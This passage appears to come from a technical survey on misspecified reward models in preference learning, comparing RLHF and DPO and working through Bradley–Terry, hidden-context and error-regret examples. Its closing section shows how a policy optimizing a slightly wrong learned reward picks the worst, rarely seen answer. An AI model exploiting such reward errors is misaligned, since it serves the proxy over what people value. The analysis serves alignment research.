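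An ordinary posterior expresses beliefs about how the data arose. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that a Gibbs posterior usually does not. They prove that it equals an ordinary posterior for some model only if the loss is a rescaled negative log-likelihood, apart from a term that does not depend on $\theta$. Otherwise they call it a "decision posterior", a set of weights for choosing among decisions. One can check this by calculating

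$$A(\theta)=\int e^{-\omega\,\ell(\theta,z)}\,dz.$$

If $A(\theta)$ is finite and the same for every $\theta$, dividing by it turns the exponential into a proper likelihood.

The newsvendor problem passes this test if the model lets demand take any value on the real line, because the integral is then $10/(9\omega)$ for every $\theta$. The vendor's Gibbs posterior is therefore an ordinary posterior, but for a different model from the normal one. In that model, the density of demand peaks at the order and falls exponentially on both sides, nine times as fast above the order as below. The vendor need not believe that demand follows this model. Passing the test also does not make the stated probabilities reliable, since the intervals were badly wrong with $\omega=1$. Route choice fails the test because streets off the chosen route add nothing to the cost however slow they are, which makes the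 integral infinite.

Some researchers think a Gibbs posterior does represent beliefs. According to *A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018), Bissiri and colleagues intended it to represent uncertainty about the parameter with the lowest expected loss, which is well defined even if no model is correct. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) goes further, arguing that anyone who uses such a posterior must be willing to offer betting odds based on it, provided $\omega$ is properly calibrated against the prior. Calibration matters because at $\omega=1$ the vendor would offer odds of 19 to 1 that the best order lies inside an interval that misses it more than half the time.

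McAlinn and Takanashi also ask why a decision maker would spread the weight over different values of $\theta$. Someone who only minimizes average cost on the data would put all the weight on the best $\theta$, which is plain IEO. Spreading the weight makes sense only if departing from the prior is also penalized, as in the formula that defines the Gibbs posterior. The prior then serves as a default rule and need not express a belief.

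Their objection matters when choosing between models. Bayesians often compare two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data, called a Bayes factor. A Gibbs posterior has a normalizing constant in place of that probability, and adding the same amount to the loss of every $\theta$ changes the constant but not the posterior. Suppose a vendor compares two demand models with $\omega=0.1$ and includes a rent of 5 a day in the costs for only one of them. After ten days, the rent changes the ratio of the constants by a factor of about 148, although it changes neither the posteriors nor the cost differences between orders. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by how well they predict new data, using a score that suits the decision.

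## Three ways in which a reward model can be misspecified

A newsvendor knows what every order would cost, so only the model of demand can be wrong. A developer who trains a reward model on human comparisons depends on more. Let $v(x,y)$ be how much people value answer $y$ to prompt $x$ when they understand it fully, and let $r^*(x,y)$ be the reward that raters act on when they compare answers. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the usual method assumes

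$$r^*=r_\theta\ \text{for some}\ \theta,\qquad P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad r^*=v,$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the curve in the Bradley–Terry model. Each of these assumptions can fail separately. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish failures of the first two but take $r^*$ itself as the target, so their analysis leaves out mistakes in the raters' judgements.

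| Error | Would more comparisons reveal it? | Would a larger network remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward class is too small | Yes | Usually |
| The choice model is wrong | Sometimes | No |
| Raters' judgements differ from what people value | No | No |

### A reward class that is too small

Suppose raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer, which have rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The reward model can only multiply length by a number $\theta$, so its scores are $\theta$, $2\theta$ and $3\theta$. If raters see every pair equally often, maximum likelihood with unlimited data gives $\theta=0.43$. The long answer gets the highest score, although raters prefer the medium one.

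The model predicts that raters will choose the long answer over the medium one 60% of the time, but they do so only 27% of the time. A hundred comparisons of that pair would be enough to reveal the error, and adding a term for squared length would remove it by letting the model match all three rewards.

A network with finitely many parameters almost certainly cannot match raters' rewards exactly for every possible text. But it may come close enough, as the flexible model did in the shortest-path experiment, where it performed only slightly worse than the correct one. Making the network larger does not help when it lacks information that the raters used.

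### Raters who differ from one another

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, aid for students from low-income families. The rewards below are made up for illustration.

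| Answer | Reward for high-income students (80% of raters) | Reward for low-income students (20%) | Average reward | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Omits the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Every student picks the answer with the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore scores the answer without the grant higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$, and a policy trained on these scores learns to omit the grant. Its average reward is 0.8 instead of 2.0.

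More comparisons would only confirm the 80%, which the model already fits perfectly. A comparison shows which answer a student prefers but not how strongly, so the data would look the same if the grant were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10. The average rewards would then be 0.4 for mentioning the grant and 0.8 for omitting it, and omitting it would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of the average rewards from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

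They also worked out what the fit does with more than two answers. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, and suppose all pairs are equally common. At the maximum of the likelihood, the scores $\hat u$ satisfy

$$\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b)=\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\bigl(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\bigr)\quad\text{for every answer } a.$$

An answer with a higher score has a larger sum on the right, so it must also have a larger sum on the left. The fit therefore ranks answers by their average win rate, as in a voting rule called the Borda count, and gives no extra weight to strong preferences.

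This is sometimes harmless. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's reward, then under mild conditions the order matches the order of the average rewards. The grant example doesn't meet this requirement, because the two groups disagree far more about one answer than about the other. The average also isn't always the right standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favoring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

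The researchers tested for hidden context in a public data set from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data is not given the standard used for each pair. The researchers gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of prompts, the one trained on harmlessness alone for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so some compromise was unavoidable, but developers who train on the combined data do not choose that compromise.

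Other kinds of data can help. In the grant example, recording each rater's income would reveal the two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying different types of raters requires rankings of at least three answers, rather than pairwise comparisons. If everyone ranks without error, even a full ranking would not show how much more the grant matters to the students who need it.

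### Differences that raters overlook

Raters can also share the same values but notice some differences more easily than others. Xing (2026) models this in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* by multiplying the reward difference in each pair by an attention factor. The ranking can change if this factor varies between pairs, while a constant factor only rescales the scores.

In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but pay less attention to the other two differences. The percentages below are for one strength of this effect.

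| Pair | Raters choose the first | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 88% | 75% |

For every pair, most raters are right, but the fitted reward model ranks B first because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. A larger network would not help, since the model already gives each answer its own score.

Here, more comparisons do reveal the misspecification. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but they add up to $0.4+2.0-0.4=2.0$. We still cannot tell from the data which reward is right. Xing proved that comparisons alone cannot separate reward from attention and from a tendency to choose one answer for other reasons.

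Xing looked for such inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from pairs of language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Giving each model a single score failed to account for about 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone ($p=0.008$). Counting ties as half a win weakened the result to $p=0.06$. The votes also combine many people and prompts, so differences between raters could produce the same pattern as inattention.

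Language models that act as raters have similar inconsistencies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that, in nearly all the data sets tested, sampling noise could not explain these inconsistencies. They remained after the researchers controlled for the prompt and for the order and labels of the options.

### Judging by what could have happened

Developers usually assume that raters compare clips of a system acting over several steps by the total reward in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that raters instead compare regret, which here means the expected reward that a clip's actions gave up relative to the best actions.

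Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and raters compare two clips of two steps each, one showing a system moving towards its goal and the other showing it moving away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters choose each one half the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a version of this example in which the worse clip has a regret of 4, so raters who compare regret choose the better clip 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's choices better in a grid-based task, and that the rewards learned with it led to better policies.

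A flexible network can hide this error by giving each action a reward equal to the negative of its regret, which fits the choices perfectly. More data would then show no misfit, but the learned function would not be the reward that raters have in mind.

The error matters less for most chatbots, because developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. It may matter more when raters judge parts of a longer chain of reasoning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead, citing psychological research on how people imagine alternatives.

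The size of the error also depends on how developers collect the judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to compare either total reward or regret, and those people's choices then closely followed the intended model. But the training failed for one of the two models when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because the process was too tiring.

### How a wrong choice model affects the inferred reward

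An inferred reward can be correct even if the assumed model of how people choose is wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied methods that infer a person's reward from their actions. These methods often assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. Here $Q$ is the expected total reward if the person takes the action and then acts optimally, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. Bradley–Terry is the same rule for a choice between two answers.

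How much error this assumption tolerates depends on what the designer needs. If the inferred reward only has to lead to the right optimal policies, people just need to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the assumption can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error.

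The guarantee for optimal policies requires that some reward reproduce the observed behavior exactly. It does not cover Xing's example because no set of scores gives all three percentages, even though most raters choose the better answer in every pair.

The designer must also make assumptions about how people discount future rewards and how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that an arbitrarily small mistake in either assumption can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes the best behavior, whatever the function $\Phi$. Suppose $\Phi$ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, and the addition is calculated with $\gamma=0.99$. It has no effect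 on the best behavior if the true discount factor is 0.99, but if the true factor is 0.98, it amounts to a bonus of 10 for entering that state. With a larger $\Phi$, an even smaller mistake in $\gamma$ can be just as harmful.

This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards might avoid it. The problem also does not arise when raters compare complete answers in a single step, because there are no later rewards to discount.

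Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too constructed tiny deviations in behavior that make the inferred reward badly wrong, but only by placing them exactly on the observed actions. They proved that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the divergence between actual and assumed behavior. In simulations and in a spacecraft-landing game with data from ten people, more accurate models of behavior led to more accurate rewards. Skalse and Abate object that a small numerical difference between two rewards can still reverse their ranking of policies.

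In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), even the ordinary error of wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inferred reward much more than the irrational behavior itself did.

### Judgements that differ from what people value

Raters can choose exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes and still prefer a worse answer. Suppose three answers have values of 2, 1 and 0, but the worst one sounds so confident that raters add 3 to its value. They then choose as if the values were 2, 1 and 3, and prefer the worst answer to the best one 73% of the time.

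The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly, so more comparisons from the same raters would only estimate the wrong reward more precisely. A larger network would reproduce the mistake more closely. To find the mistake, developers need to check the reward model against something other than the comparisons, such as questions with known answers.

Xing analyzed one experiment with such a standard, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. When the true difference between the bars was the same, people were more likely to choose the bar they had looked at longer. One extra second of looking was associated with their choice about as strongly as one step of real difference between the bars. But people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it, and judging angles is very different from judging text.

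Some raters deliberately give answers that differ from their own judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed their answers would train a system, sometimes to teach it a norm. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, which is a known weakness of the Borda count. These findings make this error plausible but do not measure its effect on the final policy.

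### Whether misspecification is certain

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behavior will ever be completely free of error, because an error-free model would have to answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. This is a strong reason to expect an error in the choice model, and the Chatbot Arena votes support that expectation. But it does not prove that every data set will violate Bradley–Terry, which can fit any result for a single pair of answers.

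The argument is weaker for the reward class, because if there are only finitely many answers, a model with a separate score for each one can represent every possible reward. Judgements match values by definition if developers want only the answers that raters approve of, but some error is almost inevitable if they want answers that people would endorse with full information and unlimited time.

Even an error that is certain to exist may be too small to matter. In the newsvendor problem, when the standard deviation was off by 1%, IEO became the better method only after about 12,000 observations. In the Arena data, the best single score per model loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison, while an evenly split vote contains one bit. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also found that Arena votes did not fit a consistent overall ranking, but GPT-4 beat every other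 model in the selection.

However, a reward model that fits the data closely can still lead to a bad decision. If the attention effects in Xing's example were ten times weaker, raters would choose A over B 51% of the time, A over C 51%, and B over C 55%. The best fit would lose about 0.0008 bits per comparison, a quarter of the loss in the Arena data, and would still rank B above A.

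## RLHF and direct preference optimization under wrong models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and described it as having no "loss of generality" compared with RLHF. That holds if the policy can take any form and the data are unlimited. If the reward model or the policy is too restricted, the two methods can produce different policies, and either method can produce the better one.

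### How the policy stands in for the reward

For a given prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

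$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The developer can therefore treat the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, as if it were the best policy for some reward. Its implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$. If raters preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ in each of $n$ comparisons, the DPO loss is

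$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\bigr).$$

Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy multiplies the reference odds of A against B by $e^{2}=7.4$. If the reference model generates both answers equally often, DPO with unlimited data produces a policy that generates A 88% of the time.

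### DPO still maximizes likelihood

RLHF is a form of ETO. DPO resembles IEO in that it merges RLHF's two steps, but its loss is still the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. That loss measures how well the implicit reward predicts raters' choices, not the value of the answers the policy would write.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what a decision-aware criterion would require. Suppose a reward model $r_\phi$ leads to the policy $\pi_\phi$, and the true reward is $r^*$. Improving the true value of $\pi_\phi$ means, at each training step, reducing

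$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\phi}\Bigl[\bigl((r^*(y)-r^*(y'))-(r_\phi(y)-r_\phi(y'))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

with the distribution of answers held fixed during the step. This criterion gives more weight to errors on answers that the resulting policy often writes. Maximum likelihood weights errors by how often each pair occurs in the data, whether or not the policy would write those answers. Developers cannot calculate the decision-aware criterion directly because they do not know $r^*$.

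### Which model is too restricted

Shi and colleagues compared the methods with unlimited data and exact optimization. They judged each policy by $J$, computed with the true reward and including the penalty for deviating from the reference model.

If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy, RLHF and DPO both find that policy. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF learns the true reward and finds the best policy in the class, while DPO may not. If only the reward class is too small, DPO finds the best policy, while RLHF may not.

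An example with three answers, A, B and C, illustrates all these cases. A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, $\beta=0.1$, and the reference model produces all three equally often. A restricted reward model must give C a score halfway between those of A and B, and a restricted policy must give C the geometric mean of the probabilities of A and B.

| What is restricted | Value of the RLHF policy | Value of the DPO policy |
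|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| The reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a restricted policy, DPO cannot raise A above C without lowering B below C. Raters prefer both A and B to C, so fitting one pair better means fitting the other worse, and the likelihood is highest when the policy does not change. RLHF learns separately that A and B are equally good, so it can find a policy that almost always writes A, which is less varied but avoids C. DPO uses the same class of policies to model raters and to choose answers, so restricting the policy also makes its statistical model wrong.

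When only the reward model is restricted, RLHF fits equal scores to all three answers and leaves the policy at the reference. A decision-aware fit could do better with the same reward model by scoring A, B and C at 1, −1 and 0. Those scores describe B badly, but they lead to a policy with a value of 0.89. As in the newsvendor example with the wrong standard deviation, the less accurate fit leads to a better decision.

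### When both models are too restricted

If the reward class matches the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, RLHF and direct preference optimization fit the same reward and produce the same policy. When one class is larger than the other, Shi and colleagues found examples in which RLHF performs better and others in which direct preference optimization does.

These examples show that no general ranking exists, but some of the differences are very small. In one, the larger reward class gives RLHF a better-fitting reward but a worse policy than DPO, with a difference in value of only about 0.000005. In another, the reward class contains a single incorrect reward function, which happens to give RLHF a value of 0.73 while DPO stays at 0.67.

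It is also unclear which restriction is more common in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that one well-known RLHF system used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, which would make the reward model the more limited of the two. But the policy has the harder task, because it has to choose each token according to how all possible continuations would turn out, while a reward model can score a finished answer. If the two networks are the same size, the policy is therefore more likely to be misspecified.

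### The dispute over the tie

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods can differ even when neither class is too small. They say that DPO assumes the RLHF policy writes the better answer of each pair more often. Whether it does depends on the reference model. For an answer $y_w$ that raters prefer to $y_l$, the condition is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}>-\frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

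If the reference model produces the better answer in the earlier pair only 1% of the time, a reward difference of 1 with $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the odds of that answer by 7.4, which raises its probability to 7%. The RLHF policy still produces the worse answer more often because the penalty keeps it close to the reference.

However, the derivation of DPO does not require the RLHF policy to produce the better answer more often than the worse one. If raters choose the better answer 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference is 1, and the policy then produces the better answer 7% of the time. With unlimited data of this kind, RLHF and DPO still give the same policy.

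Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they treat the preferred answer in each pair as fixed. If raters always choose the same answer, DPO can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the two answers without limit. A reward model fitted to these labels has the same problem, because it would also widen the gap between its scores without limit.

Yang and colleagues identify a real risk that training can reduce the DPO loss while the policy still prefers the worse answer. Their alternative, constrained preference optimization, adds constraints that push the policy to prefer the answers raters chose. This changes the objective, because they themselves describe the RLHF policy in such cases as the best balance between reward and the penalty.

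### Experiments with known rewards

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward, so they could measure how good each policy was. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000, and ran each experiment three times.

They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and they restricted the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

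| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Fully trained | RLHF's advantage grew as they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 1 and 4 |
| Exact | Restricted | RLHF did better |
| Restricted | Fully trained | Online DPO did better |
| Restricted | Restricted | Online DPO did better |

The results fit the theory, but they are for online DPO, which collects new comparisons of answers from the current policy. In the first two rows, RLHF used the true reward, which developers do not have.

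Shi and colleagues cite larger studies with similar patterns. RLHF outperformed DPO when it had a perfect reward signal or a good reward model. DPO outperformed RLHF in the original DPO experiments, where RLHF used a reward model that Shi and colleagues consider relatively weak. These studies were not designed to isolate misspecification, so other differences between the training procedures may also have contributed.

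### How much data each method needs

Even when the reward and policy classes are both adequate, RLHF may need fewer comparisons than direct preference optimization. Shi and colleagues studied two-token answers in which the true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity, but a policy cannot because its probability for the first token must also reflect the value of the possible second tokens. That value depends on the reference model and can involve all $d$ features.

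They measured the average squared error in reward differences over the pairs in the data. For $n$ comparisons, the errors are of order

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for reward learning},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 345, so reward learning would need about a third as much data if the constants were the same. This 5% share is realistic, since one cited study found that an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features.

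The advantage depends on how developers fit the reward model. To get the fast rate, they must limit the number of features the model uses, which generally requires searching many subsets of features. A more practical method penalizes large coefficients, but its guaranteed error is only of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, or about a million comparisons with 1,000 features. With that many comparisons, the practical method has a weaker guarantee than DPO, so the theorem does not show that it beats DPO.

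In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety data set, separate reward models outperformed the implicit rewards from DPO as the amount of data fell. This held whether the labels recorded which answer was better overall or which was safer.

### DPO as a weighted projection

The example in which DPO leaves the policy unchanged depends on A and B having equal rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls that case degenerate and shows that DPO can also make a policy worse than the reference policy.

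Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, and let $n_{a,b}$ be the number of times raters compare answers $a$ and $b$. For a single prompt, Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO with exact preference probabilities selects

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{a,b}n_{a,b}\,d\bigl(p^*(a,b)\,\|\,p_r(a,b)\bigr).$$

Here $p^*(a,b)$ is the true probability that raters choose $a$ over $b$, $p_r(a,b)$ is the probability under reward $r$, and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the rewards its policy can express, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare often. If the true reward is in $\mathcal R$, it fits every pair perfectly and the weights do not affect the result. Otherwise, the weights determine how DPO trades off errors across pairs.

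In their example, A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{e^\theta+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\bigl(e^\theta,\;e^{-\theta},\;1\bigr).$$

The reference model has $\theta=0$ and produces each answer a third of the time. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, up to a shared constant. No value of $\theta$ gives both A and B a higher reward than C.

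If raters mainly compare A with C, DPO raises $\theta$ to match their preference for A. A higher $\theta$ also lowers the probability of B, the best answer, but too few comparisons involve B to affect the fit much. The table gives the results for unlimited data and raters who follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

| Method | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
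| DPO, with A–C compared ten times as often as each other pair | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, with all pairs compared equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | −1.00 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

Changing only the comparison frequencies reverses the ranking of A and B. More data with the same frequencies would not help. Raters compare every pair and the reference model writes every answer equally often, so the problem is not a lack of coverage.

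RLHF avoids the reversal here because its reward model is correct. If the reward model were limited to scores of the form $(\theta,-\theta,0)$, maximum likelihood would give the same $\theta$ as DPO, and RLHF would produce the same policy.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. These numbers can account for parts of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without any restriction, they could explain all the preferences and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires, for a single prompt, that

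$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr]=0.$$

The gradient measures how the policy's probabilities change with its parameters near the reference model. Under this condition, adding $\delta$ to the reward does not change which small policy adjustment is best.

In the three-answer example, the condition requires A and B to have the same $\delta$. The fitted rewards are then $\theta+\delta_A$, $-\theta+\delta_A$ and $\delta_C$. Setting $\theta=-0.5$, $\delta_A=1.5$ and $\delta_C=0$ reproduces the true rewards exactly. The comparison frequencies no longer affect $\theta$, and the average reward rises to 1.20.

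That is still below RLHF's 1.42. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. With $\beta=1$, the approximation is poor in this example. In large networks, they enforce the condition only approximately, through a penalty estimated from the training data.

AuxDPO was tested on two Llama models and one Qwen model, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One test used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers each. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which scored 25.4% before preference training. IPO and DPOP are existing variants of DPO.

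| Method | Trained on general preference data | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

In twelve other tests, Gopalan and colleagues measured how often each model gave the preferred answer a higher score. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve, although IPO beat AuxDPO in at least one. They did not compare AuxDPO with RLHF, whose solution it is meant to approximate, so the tests don't show how much of the gap to RLHF remains.

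### A likelihood fit follows the data

Reward models in RLHF are also sensitive to comparison frequencies. The earlier reward model could only multiply length by $\theta$, and the short, medium and long answers had rewards of 0, 2 and 1. With equal numbers of comparisons, it scored the long answer highest. If almost all comparisons were between the short and medium answers, $\theta$ would be close to 2. If almost all were between the medium and long answers, $\theta$ would be close to −1, and the short answer, which is the worst, would score highest.

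Maximum likelihood under a wrong model fits most closely where it has the most data, so the pseudo-true parameter depends on which pairs raters compare. In RLHF the misspecified model is the reward model, and in DPO it is the policy's implicit reward. Developers often collect comparisons of answers from the reference model, so the fit may be poor for answers that become common only after training.

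Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe this dependence through the distributions of chosen answers, $\pi_w$, and rejected answers, $\pi_l$. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws from these distributions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues present this result as not requiring Bradley–Terry, and conclude that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies. But their independence assumption implies Bradley–Terry with reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. A sufficiently flexible reward model would learn the same reward from the same data, so the formula alone does not show that the methods differ.

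RLHF and DPO can differ in how they treat answers missing from the comparison data. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has no signal that directly raises the probability of a good answer if it is missing. RLHF can reward such an answer if the policy happens to generate it, but only if the reward model scores it correctly without having seen it.

Online DPO collects comparisons from the current policy, so the data concentrate on the responses that policy produces most often. Shi and colleagues give an example in which responses A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and the policy again cannot place both A and B above C. A policy trained with ordinary DPO produces A 59% of the time. Online DPO raises this to 87%, the most the policy class allows, because comparisons between B and C become rare as the policy produces B less often.

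In another of their examples, A and B each have a reward of 12 and C has a reward of 0. Online DPO stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 8.0, although another policy in the class has a value of 9.9. This happens even with a sampling method designed to bring online DPO closer to the true objective.

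## When an accurate reward model gives a bad policy, and what has been tried

A reward model with a small average error can still lead to a policy with a large regret. The average error depends on which answers are common in the reward model's data, but training can make rare answers common, and the policy's regret depends on the answers it produces after training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

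Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 39% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 2.0 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 99% of the data, and its average absolute error is 0.02. In random pairs of different answers, it scores the better one higher 96% of the time. Yet a policy that maximizes it always writes C, the worst answer. If the learned reward were instead 0.02 too high for every answer, the average error would be the same, but the policy would write A.

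### What a low error guarantees

Fluri and colleagues measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and divide the reward error by the range of the true reward. They call a data distribution $D$ safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

If every possible answer has some probability in the data, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition in a summary of the paper. For a single prompt, it becomes

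$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_y D(y).$$

For $L=0.5$, the example above needs an average error below 0.0035. The exact limit is 0.01, because the smallest average error that makes C look as good as A comes from overrating C by 1. But a language model can write so many different answers that the rarest have almost no probability, which makes the required error too small to reach.

The result is less favorable if $\varepsilon$ is fixed in advance. The data are then unsafe whenever some policy with regret of at least $L$ gives only answers that together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can overrate all of those answers and still have a low average error. No data distribution is safe if at least $1/\varepsilon$ policies have regret this high and share no answers. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, a hundred such policies are enough, because at least one of them must have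 answers that make up no more than 1% of the data.

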